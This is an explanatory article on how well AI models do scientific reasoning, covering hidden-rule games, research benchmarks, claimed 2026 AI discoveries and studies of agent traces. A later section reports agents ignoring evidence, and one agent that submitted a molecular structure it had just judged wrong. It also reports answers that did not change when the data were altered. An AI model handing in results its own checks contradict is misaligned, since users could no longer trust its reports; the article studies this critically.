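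Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 17.3, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0 and Kimi K2, a model with downloadable weights, with 16.2. The weakest models scored between 11 and 12. A perfect score of 30 is impossible because even an ideal player needs some experiments. The abstract mentions 12 models, but the table has 15 entries, including two for Gemini 3 Flash at different reasoning settings.

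The scores understate how often models found the rules. GPT-5.2 Pro eventually solved 97% of its rounds, more than any other model, but came fifth because it waited an average of 4.6 turns to answer after reaching the right rule. To separate finding a rule from deciding when to answer, Louapre also calculated a score without penalties, which gives credit as soon as the model's working hypothesis is right. GPT-5.2 Pro scored more than six points higher on this measure, and Kimi K2 less than three points higher.

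When should a player guess? Let p be the probability that the current hypothesis is right. If it is right, guessing now saves the point that another turn would cost. If it is wrong, guessing costs two points. The expected gain from guessing is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

which is positive when p is above two thirds. This assumes that waiting would expose a wrong hypothesis before the player guessed it. If the next card would do so only half the time, waiting avoids only half of the expected penalty, and the threshold falls to one half.

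A player can follow this rule only if its confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. When models reported 80% confidence, their hypotheses were often right only about 20% of the time. A guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 1.4 points on average. Most models limited their losses by rarely guessing below 80% reported confidence, and some waited for 90%.

Some of the overconfidence may come from counting every turn. A model stuck on a wrong rule can repeat it confidently for ten turns, and all ten count against it. A model with the right rule usually guesses it within a turn or so, which ends the round. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best calibrated model, probably in part because it tends to hold on to right answers.

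Models also proposed some rules that were too complicated. In one game, the ranks had to come in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 included this in its hypothesis but added that cards in odd positions must be spades, cards in even positions must be diamonds, and no rank could appear more than twice. The pattern of suits fitted every card accepted so far, but the limit on ranks didn't, because the line already contained three nines. Models also averaged more points on "only spades" (25) than on "no spades" (20), although any card provides the same information about both rules.

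Eleusis has no human baseline, so we can't say whether 17.3 is good. Louapre also didn't analyse whether the models chose informative cards.

### Are the experiments informative?

Information theory provides a way to measure this. Suppose several rules still fit the evidence, and each predicts a definite yes or no for the next test. If p is the combined probability of the rules that predict yes, the expected information gain in bits is

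gain = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If eight rules are equally likely and four of them predict a yes, a test provides 1 bit of information, because either answer eliminates half the rules. If seven predict a yes, the test provides 0.54 bits on average. If all eight do, it provides none, so someone who has considered only rules that 8, 10, 12 fits learns nothing by testing it.

*Playing ZendoWorld* used expected information gain to measure how informative tests were in its version of Zendo. An agent based on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, proposed scenes much like those it had already seen, and after about ten examples its tests yielded almost no information. Random scenes were more informative. These measurements used written descriptions of the scenes, so errors in interpreting images can't explain the results.

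The same paper has the best human baseline for any of these games. Nineteen people played games with six of the rules, ten games per rule, with the same limit of 30 examples. They won 73.3% of their games, while the GPT-5 mini agent won 40% on the same six rules. The paper reports that agents using newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, also did far worse than people.

A player who chooses experiments that split the remaining possible rules evenly should predict the results correctly about half the time. People predicted the results of their own experiments correctly 53.9% of the time. One of the other agents was right 75.2% of the time but won only 13.6% of its games. A high rate of correct predictions can mean that the player already knows the rule, or that it keeps running experiments with obvious results.

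Doing well in a game is also an imperfect sign of knowing its rule. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), players who could state the hidden rules better also tended to play more efficiently, but the correlation was weaker for models (0.54) than for people (0.85). Models may sometimes succeed by repeating examples that worked before.

Two studies from 2026 looked at confirmation bias. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced Wason's numbers with words. For example, the rule might be "animals" when the examples the player sees, "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis", suggest the narrower rule "vertebrates". The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2 Chat, found the rule in 75 of 100 games. Only 27% of its tests fitted its current hypothesis, compared with 66% to 82% for the models that weren't trained to reason at length. In 23 of its 25 failed games, GPT-5.2 Chat had at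 some point tried a hypothesis about spelling, such as that all the words start with the same letter.

Among the 12 models, those that ran more confirming tests found fewer rules. This doesn't show that confirming tests caused the failures, since a stronger model could be better at both choosing tests and thinking of hypotheses. The game also always starts with examples that suggest too narrow a rule, so players who test outside their hypothesis have an advantage.

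Jhaveri and colleagues have better evidence about the cause, because they changed how the same models chose their tests. Each model had to find a rule about triples of numbers and could make up to 45 tests, with a new guess at the rule before each one. Every model favoured tests that fitted its own hypothesis. The researchers then gave the models two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first was to pick a property of the previous triple and build a triple with the opposite property. The second was to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't.

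With these instructions, the average success rate of the six models running in reasoning mode rose from 42% to 56%. Results for the five models without it were mixed. More varied testing therefore seems to help models that can use the results.

Confirmation bias is only part of the explanation. When the researchers turned on reasoning mode in Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though it ran far fewer tests that broke its hypothesis. It presumably made better use of the answers it got.

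### Models of late 2026

A low score in a game with hidden rules could mean that the model couldn't find the rules or that it couldn't play well even if it knew them. *Witness* (2026) separated these two explanations by putting the rules of eight puzzle games in the prompt. Claude Opus 5 scored 63.7 with only general advice about forming and testing hypotheses. With the rules, it scored 97.8 and solved every level. Its main difficulty was therefore finding the rules, although it could evidently find many of them. Qwen3.8-27B scored 9.1 with the general advice and 10.1 with the rules. Its low score is weak evidence about its ability to find rules, because it made little use of them even when they were provided.

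In most of these games, the player knows there is a rule to find. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), for example, gives a model a fixed number of rounds of experiments to work out the force law of a simulated world, then checks its predictions and its explanation. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tell a model only to explore freely and report what it learns. Their system, LongChang, puts the model in a simulated room with balls and boxes. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one physical law differs from ours. The model has up to 100 turns to push, throw and hold objects, and can build tools such as a pendulum.

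A report counts as a discovery if it correctly states the altered law and when that law applies, and if the model's experiments support every claim in the report. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs. The other 11 models, including Claude Opus 5, made none.

In one room, a constant force pushes the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object suspends the force for ten units of time. GPT-6 Astra was holding the blue ball when the red one started to move. It postponed the collision it had planned, measured the delay and worked out the law. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but continued with its original plan.

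GPT-6 Astra also designed an experiment to decide between two theories. When a red ball and a blue ball collided, both changed colour, and a second collision changed them back. The balls could be swapping colours, or each could be switching between red and blue regardless of the other's colour. Two red balls would stay red if they swapped colours, but turn blue if each switched. GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide, and they stayed red. If the two theories seemed equally likely beforehand, the test provided one full bit of information.

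The zeros for the other models should be read with caution. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, the same as GPT-6 Astra's discovery rate, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. GPT-6 Astra passed that check in 97.6% of its runs. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, also from OpenAI, and the two OpenAI models in the test had the highest pass rates on evidence. They may have made more careful claims, but the study included no human check of the judge. A single unsupported claim also fails a report, which puts models that make more claims at a disadvantage.

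Some of the failures were real errors, though. In the one room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of reports because they described altered laws or gave unsupported explanations. DeepSeek's model inferred that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it after the same push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could have explained the difference.

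Yang and colleagues then told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue for each room. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. The percentages fit 42 runs, three in each altered room, so this is a rise from seven discoveries to 12, or about 1.3 standard errors. That is weak evidence that the clues helped. The model still missed the law in most runs, which suggests that most of the difficulty remains even when it knows the laws might be altered. It often had good evidence for part of a law, such as an attraction between two red balls, without establishing how the force changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls.

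Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help either. GPT-6 Astra still stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions unresolved. Yang and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how often a person in the same room, with no hint that anything was wrong, would have kept going long enough to find the law.

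## How well do current models do on research-level science?

Unlike a game with a hidden rule, research requires a lot of background knowledge. For a while, the usual test of expert knowledge was GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. When it came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% and experts scored 70%. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Newer tests rely less on multiple choice, and their problems are closer to the ones scientists work on.

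### Problems written by working scientists

FrontierScience, a benchmark from OpenAI, has two parts. For the Olympiad part, 42 former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote problems that each have one short answer. In one biology problem, a drug makes cells produce a shorter version of a gene's RNA than expected, and adding a second drug mostly restores the longer one. The solver has to name the cause, which is how fast an enzyme copies the gene.

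For the Research part, 45 scientists wrote problems from their own fields, each meant to take a researcher at least three to five hours. Every problem has a ten-point marking scheme that covers intermediate steps as well as the conclusion, because an essay on polymer chemistry can't be matched against a reference answer. GPT-5 marks the answers, and seven points count as a success.

GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the Research part. The Research score leaves out some partial success, because a model that earned six points on every problem would get zero. With 60 public problems, the standard error could be more than five percentage points, so GPT-5's tie with GPT-5.2 on this part doesn't show much about which is better. GPT-5 also graded its own answers there, which might have raised its score. But the makers threw out or rewrote problems that OpenAI's internal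 models did well on, and they expect the test to be biased against those models.

Wang and colleagues didn't test any people. They note that a fair baseline might need experts in each speciality because the problems are so specialised. Without human scores, we can't say whether 25% is worse than a good chemist would do on problems outside their own branch of chemistry.

CritPt covers only physics. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes 71 challenges that more than 50 physicists built from their own research. It also includes 190 smaller "checkpoint" tasks. Some challenges change a published result so that the old answer no longer applies, and others ask for a difficult step that a paper left out. Answers such as long decimals and complicated formulas are hard to guess, and the solutions to 70 of the challenges are private. Epoch AI,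 a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says expert review took more than 40 hours per challenge on average.

GPT-5 scored 5.7% on the full CritPt challenges. In an early independent test reported by the technology news site The Decoder, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 9.1%. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a ranking called *CritPt Benchmark*, where the highest score as of late November 2026 was 35.7%. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, which lets a model work through a problem as an agent, also raised scores considerably.

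| Model | Set-up | CritPt score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | No tools | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Code and web search | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | No agent software | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | No agent software | 8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | physics-intern | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | physics-intern | 31.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No agent software | 35.7% |

The best score roughly quadrupled in about a year. That increase is too large to be luck, since the standard error on 70 problems is less than six points, and contamination is an unlikely explanation because the solutions are private. The Kimi result shows that some of the early failures came from how the model worked on the problem, as with the direct answers on BBH, and not from a fixed limit on its ability.

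Still, Fable 5.2 fails almost two-thirds of the challenges, which the physicists compare to warm-up exercises for junior graduate students. That comparison is their own judgement, and people often underestimate how hard their speciality is for others. Giving the test to a group of students would be a much better way to measure its difficulty.

Models can score much higher in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of original problems by expert mathematicians. This may be partly because physicists have to decide which effects to ignore, and Zhu and colleagues stress how much physics depends on such assumptions.

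Errors in the answer key could also lower scores on CritPt. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, even though experts had vetted them. If 42% of CritPt's answers were wrong, a perfect physicist would score only 58%. That error rate is an extreme assumption, but CritPt's makers have also released a revised version. Scores on the revised version aren't comparable with those in the table, because Artificial Analysis' main index uses only the 40 hardest revised problems and models can run code while solving them, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

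### Predicting what an experiment will find

Scientists choosing between experiments have to guess how each will turn out. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, tested how well models can do this, using 405 questions about real experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. The experiments were published after March 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen the results in training, and they couldn't search the web. In one question, researchers exposed the larvae of a marine worm to several antifreeze chemicals before freezing them. The task is to predict which chemical would let the most larvae survive after three minutes' exposure, and the correct answer is that all of them did equally well.

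The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. About 40% of the questions are multiple-choice with three or four options, so someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13% overall. The weakest model therefore did barely better than guessing. The experts weren't far ahead of it, even though the researchers had matched them to questions in their own subfields. The percentages given for the experts' qualifications are consistent with a group of 39 people, most with doctorates.

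A low score on predicting experimental results doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning. Researchers have less reason to run an experiment if its result is easy to predict, and journals tend to prefer surprising results. The highest score possible without running the experiments is unknown.

More importantly, the experts' judgments of which predictions to trust were more reliable than the models'. Both groups rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they called infeasible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they called feasible. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% even when they reported high confidence and rated the outcome highly feasible to predict. A laboratory that skipped some experiments would therefore make far fewer errors by relying on predictions the experts rated feasible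 than on the models' most confident ones.

The best of these models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025. Current models may have been trained on the papers behind these questions, so a fair test would need experiments published after those models were trained.

Models do much better at describing results that already exist. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, gave models data and asked six kinds of question. On open-ended questions about synthetic data, GPT-5.4 got 95% right when it only had to describe the data, 53% when it had to estimate the effect of an intervention, and 47% when it had to explain the process behind the data. Its score for explanation rose to 83% when it could choose from a list. Recognising a good explanation is evidently easier than producing one, which is a reason to be careful with any multiple-choice test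 of science, including SIT.

One result in the same study suggests that a higher score doesn't always mean better scientific reasoning. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model from 2024, scored 5% on the open-ended questions. After training on other questions from the benchmark, it scored 53%, close to GPT-5.4's overall 58%. It had probably learned what these questions look for and how to answer them, rather than become almost as good a scientist as GPT-5.4.

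### Why question scores and project scores came apart

A model can be good at the individual tasks that make up a research project without being good at the whole project. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested both. Experts chose research projects, divided them into 43 "scenarios" such as predicting the product of a reaction, and collected 1,125 questions about these scenarios. The models also worked on eight whole projects. In each, a model proposed candidates, such as molecules or equations, a program evaluated them, and the best went into the next round.

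GPT-5 averaged 0.66 over the scenarios, the highest of 11 models, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. It scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond. Its scores on individual scenarios varied widely, even within chemistry. It scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis, working backwards from a molecule to simpler ingredients that could make it, but only 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a record of how the molecule's atoms respond to radio waves in a magnetic field. These scores are consistent with 41 right answers out of 48 and 7 out of 31, so the gap is far too large to be luck. GPT-5's chemistry average of 0.60 is therefore a poor guide to how much it would help a chemist with either task.

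Good scores on questions went with good project results in several areas, including gene editing and finding equations that fit data. There were two exceptions: one project had poor results despite good question scores, and another had good results despite poor question scores.

| Project | Related question scores | Project result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a complete synthesis route | High | No better than older specialised software |
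| Finding the most polarisable metal complex | Low | Best of 1.37 million found within 100 suggestions |

In the synthesis project, a model has to get every reaction in a route right. At 85% accuracy per step, a six-step route would be right only 38% of the time. The models also had trouble writing the molecules down. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, such as CCO for ethanol, and a program rejects the line if it doesn't describe a possible molecule. GPT-5 could write valid lines on their own but made more mistakes in the middle of a route. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length, made fewer mistakes and got the best result.

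In the metal project, the models suggested metal complexes, which are metal atoms with other molecules attached. For each suggestion, the program gave them the complex's polarisability, which is how easily an electric field distorts its electrons. The models were poor at predicting properties such as a complex's spin state, but they didn't need to. They only had to identify what the best complexes had in common and propose more like them. A random choice of 100 complexes would include the best one about once in 13,700 attempts, so the models were clearly doing better than chance. Song and colleagues conclude that seeing which direction to search in can matter more than detailed knowledge.

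Another explanation for part of the mismatch is that the related questions were few and covered properties other than polarisability. Ten were on metal complexes and eight on redox potentials. A low score on 18 questions about something slightly different is a poor basis for predicting how a project will go.

Both results are relevant to the definition of scientific reasoning. The models did well on the metal project, which, unlike the questions, involved repeated proposals, tests and revisions. But people had already chosen the goal, the set of candidates and the test. The models in both projects date from 2025 or earlier, and Song and colleagues used a single search method.

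*PhysClosureBench*, a test from October 2026, leaves more of the work to the model. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 50 research questions from published physics studies, mostly about how strong or very short pulses of light affect matter. The models had to decide what to simulate, which checks to run and what the results showed. Each model had three attempts at every question. An attempt counted as complete only if it produced all the evidence needed for the answer and satisfied the conditions under which the answer holds.

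Claude Opus 5 did best, with 32.7% of its attempts complete. It met 86% of the criteria for setting up the physics, but only 53% of those for explaining the mechanism. Partial credit would have hidden much of this weakness, since 36% of all attempts that earned at least eight out of ten points for individual steps still didn't fully answer the question.

Opus 5 completed 18% of the questions in all three attempts. If every question had been equally hard for it, that figure would have been only 3.5%. So it could solve some questions fairly reliably and others rarely or never. The exact figures depend on the marker, GPT-5.6 Sol, which agreed with human physicists in about 82% of the cases they reviewed.

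### What models achieved in 2026

Models made several new discoveries in 2026, which few people would have expected from these scores. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, writes that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. For most of these results, therefore, the model did the mathematics and people only supplied the problem.

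The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with a version of the proof that a computer can check. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. People still have to check carefully that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, but this is a smaller job than checking the whole proof. For example, Epoch AI built a benchmark from 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had AI translate 18 of them into Lean, and it is seeking more experts to review the translations.

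In computer science, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees on 23 November. They said the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and they verified, simplified and clarified the result (quoted in Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that would join a group of towns. The new algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open problem for decades.

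In cryptography, Claude Mythos Preview worked with one researcher to find an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was meant to withstand quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that this took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of a key, so breaking a key with 128 bits of strength would take about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, or 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026).

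For most of the mathematics, people only posed the question. For the algorithm, they also checked and rewrote the answer, and for HAWK, a researcher took part in the search. None of the three results needed new observations of the world. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and a cryptographer can test an attack against the scheme's published design.

### An enzyme system that still needs an experiment

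Claims in biology are harder to settle this way. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that cuts up the DNA of invading viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR after searching DNA databases for 21 hours.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reports that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic responded that Claude doesn't train on users' conversations and that the company's biology team can't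 see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, *New York Times*, September 2026).

If that is right, the agents could have found the system independently, since two groups searching DNA for relatives of CRISPR may well find the same one. But Anthropic's answer doesn't address how much people guided the search. Someone who tells the agents which family of enzymes to look at, and what an interesting one would look like, has already formed much of the hypothesis. The agents would then have done a very large search, which is valuable but different from deciding what to look for. A full record of the agents' instructions would settle most of the question of how much people guided them.

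The overlap with the Copenhagen work makes a mistake in the finding somewhat less likely. But as of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. Their resemblance to CRISPR suggests some possibilities. A biologist would have to make and test the enzymes to find out which is right, because another 950 agents reading the same databases couldn't settle it.

Models may also be less well prepared for this kind of science. Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning4Sciences*, surveyed 28 disciplines and found the most training data, specialised models and benchmarks in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and far fewer in fields that depend on laboratory work or fieldwork. These counts don't measure how well models perform, but having fewer benchmarks means there is less evidence about models in those fields.

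### What a discovery proves that a score doesn't

A solved open problem is good evidence in ways that no benchmark score can be. The model can't have memorised the answer if nobody had it, which is why the Copenhagen team's unpublished work matters so much. There is also no answer key that might contain errors. And because devising a minimum spanning tree algorithm is itself computer science, nobody has to argue about whether it measures the ability to do computer science.

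But we can't tell from a discovery how often the model succeeds. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving any open problem, and people try it on 400 of them. The chance that it solves at least one is 98%, and the news will cover the four or so successes but not the 396 or so failures. Someone who hears only about the successes could easily think the model solves most of what it tries.

Outsiders usually know little about how many attempts lie behind AI results on open problems. Many people have tried to solve the Erdős problems with AI, for example, and Epoch AI asks which problems they tried, with which models and how much computing power. It doesn't expect complete answers, since anyone can try. OpenAI's October results are an exception because we have a rough number of attempts. The model produced full solutions or partial progress on 372 of about 4,000 open research problems, or 9%,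 so the rate of full solutions must be lower. That is remarkable given that most problems were tried with only one prompt, though the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten.

Unlike a discovery, a benchmark comes with a fixed list of problems and a count of the failures, so it is the better guide for a physicist who wants to know whether a model will solve the problem she is working on. But it is a worse guide to the most a model can do, because the people who run it can't drop problems that don't suit the model and rarely spend $100,000 on a single problem. A model that fails most of CritPt could therefore still make a discovery in physics if people let it try enough problems or work long enough on the right one.

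Hidden failures matter more in empirical science than in mathematics. A valid proof is still valid if the model failed at 3,999 other problems first, but in an empirical science, more attempts make it more likely that some successes are due to luck. If agents test 100 false hypotheses against a dataset, and each has a 5% chance of fitting by luck, about five will look like discoveries. Reporting only those five would be seriously misleading, and the usual remedy is to test them again on data not used in the search.

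## When a model's scientific answer is right, did the evidence produce it?

Testing a finding on new data guards against luck, but a model can also get a scientific question right without using the data it was given, by remembering the answer or ruling out the alternatives. To check for this, researchers can read the steps an agent took before it answered, or change the data and see whether the answer changes.

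### Labelling the steps

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks are routine workflows, such as simulating how a material melts. Others require inquiry. In one, the agent has to identify unknown metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, measuring acidity and doing flame tests. Pointless tests waste the limited supply of solution.

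The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Each ran with two scaffolds, which are software that passes a model's requests to tools and returns the results. With the ReAct scaffold, the model writes out its thoughts along with its requests. With structured tool calling, it sends requests in a fixed format and doesn't have to explain them.

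To study the reasoning, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in the records, called traces, of about 620 of the ReAct runs. The examples here are invented.

| Label | Example from the ion task |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | "The solution probably contains silver." |
| Test | The agent adds a chloride solution |
| Evidence | A white solid forms |
| Judgment | "This fits silver, but lead would do the same." |
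| Update | "It could be silver or lead." |
| Commitment | The agent settles on silver and won't reconsider |

Claude then linked the steps, for example from a hypothesis to the test that addresses it. A hypothesis not linked to any test counts as an untested claim. Evidence counts as ignored if no later hypothesis, judgment or commitment draws on it.

| Share of traces containing | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
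|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| An untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| A belief revised after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |

(The appendix also has a passage with very different figures for two of the models, including 4% and 1% for revision. The figures in the table fit the overall rates much better.)

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these agents carry out scientific workflows without reasoning scientifically.

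### How bad is 68%?

A trace counts towards the 68% if the agent ignored evidence even once, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains. Suppose an agent ignores one observation in 20. After 22 observations, the chance that it has ignored at least one is 1 − 0.95²², or 68%. The measure therefore penalises agents that collect more evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best-performing model, tended to make the most tool calls and had the highest rate of ignored evidence.

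The labelling rules add to the problem because they count everything a tool returns as evidence, even a list of files. They also allow no direct link from evidence to the next test, so an agent that reads a file name and uses it in its next command without comment appears to have ignored it. This probably helps explain why the rate was highest in routine workflows (82%), which produce many messages that call for no change of belief, and lowest in the tasks that require inquiry (60%).

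Claude was also told to leave out any link it was unsure of, and it read the traces in windows of 20 messages, so it could have missed links between distant steps. Every missing link makes the agent's reasoning look worse. Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels. This supports the links Claude drew, but it is weaker evidence that Claude found all of them, because missing links are harder for a reviewer to notice.

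The 26% is also easy to misread because it is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. The share of traces with a contradiction that the agent never resolved is more informative. It was 23% for Claude, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. The traces in which Claude revised a belief after refutation therefore outnumbered those in which it left a contradiction unresolved.

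Some of the failures are clearly real, however. In one run, Claude had to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of its candidate, saw a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed one from only three, and wrote that the candidate must be wrong. It then submitted that candidate as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can have errors. The rate of untested claims is also more worrying than the rate of ignored evidence, because it was higher in tasks that require inquiry (63%) than overall.

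### What the 41.4% measures

The abstract attributes 41.4% of the explained variance in performance to the base model and 1.5% to the scaffold. To get these figures, the researchers first gave each model short questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires. They estimated its ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

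Here θ is the model's ability in the domain, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

They then predicted success on the full tasks from these abilities, the domain and scope of the task, the scaffold, and the length of the tool descriptions. The 41.4% is the share for estimated reasoning ability alone. The appendix gives 45.2% for the model as a whole, including its knowledge.

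The share of variance a factor explains depends on how much each factor varied in the study. If three runners of very different ability each try two similar pairs of shoes, the shoes will explain almost none of the variation in their times, but a bigger change in equipment could still help. The three models differed widely in ability, while both scaffolds were deliberately simple. The study didn't test scaffolds that plan ahead, summarise earlier work or coordinate several agents.

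Even the choice between these two scaffolds sometimes made a large difference. When the task was to place a molecule on the surface of a catalyst, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0% with ReAct and 100% with structured tool calling. Formatting errors, which appeared in 41% of the model's traces, probably explain the gap. The analysis assigns each scaffold a single effect across all models and domains, so it can't represent a scaffold that greatly helps one model and barely affects the others.

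The 1.5% figure is therefore good evidence that switching between these two scaffolds made little difference on average, but weak evidence for the abstract's broader claim that "scaffold engineering alone cannot repair" the failures.

The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Science News reports that nobody has yet run the test on reasoning models, but GPT-OSS-120B does produce reasoning text before it answers.

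### Does a right answer need a good process?

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that a result counts as knowledge only if the process that produced it justifies it. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief but doesn't know the time. An agent that gets the right answer while ignoring contrary evidence is in a similar position, because nobody can tell whether it will be right next time. Kevin Jablonka, who worked on the study, told Science News that people typically can't trust a scientific result unless they trust the process too.

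Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, instead holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain that process. An experienced birdwatcher may name a distant bird at a glance without being able to say how she did it. If she is nearly always right, her identification is good evidence of what the bird is. By this standard, an agent with a long record of right answers deserves trust on similar tasks, even if its reasoning traces are untidy.

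The two views give the same practical advice on most of the study's tasks. On the hardest versions of the ion and molecule tasks, even the best set-up scored below 60%, so a reliabilist wouldn't trust it either. The views differ on workflows, where the best agents scored near the maximum on some tasks even though agents ignored evidence most often on workflow tasks. A reliabilist would use those agents, with good reason.

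Reliabilism is harder to apply to a new discovery because the process that produced it may have no record of success on similar problems. That matters little for a proof, which a mathematician can check directly. But if the result is an explanation of why a catalyst slows down, and nobody has repeated the experiments, most of the evidence for it is the quality of the process.

Scoring the process can give very different results from scoring the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined solutions to science problems and flagged those that reached the right answer by guessing, numerical search or trying out possibilities, without a valid derivation. Such solutions were rare on common problems (2.2%) but much more frequent at Olympiad level (28.3%) and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions (37.4%). Depending on the model, they made up between 8.2% and 44.1%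 of the answers credited as correct. Guessing is unreliable, but searching through every possibility can be more reliable than a long derivation, and is a problem mainly for benchmarks meant to measure derivation.

### Why a single run can't settle it

Even when a trace is read perfectly, the reasoning it contains may not be what determined the model's answer. Codex scored well after being shown invalid worked examples, which is a reason for caution. Zhang and Li (2026) prove a more general point in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, where they call an answer evidence-grounded if it depends on the supplied data and changes when the data change.

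Suppose two agents run the same commands on a dataset, write the same text and give the same answer. When someone edits the data to support a different answer, only one agent changes its answer. A grader who saw only the original runs would have identical records for both agents, so would have to give them the same score. A score based on a single run therefore can't establish that the evidence produced the answer. The record of a run can still show that an agent didn't use the data, for example if it never opened the data file.

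Zhang and Li therefore ran the same agents on several versions of each dataset. One question is which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon". Endothelial cells line blood vessels, and the options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The data record how active each gene is in individual cells. To find the answer that the data support, a program takes each gene's average activity in endothelial cells, subtracts its average in all other cells, and picks the gene with the highest result. In the original data, that gene is PECAM1.

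| Version | Change to the data | Answer the data support | Answers in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 |
| Intact | Shuffle the cells and genes, rename the cells and donors | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 |
| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | None | PECAM1 in all 16, though three runs reported that the data couldn't decide |
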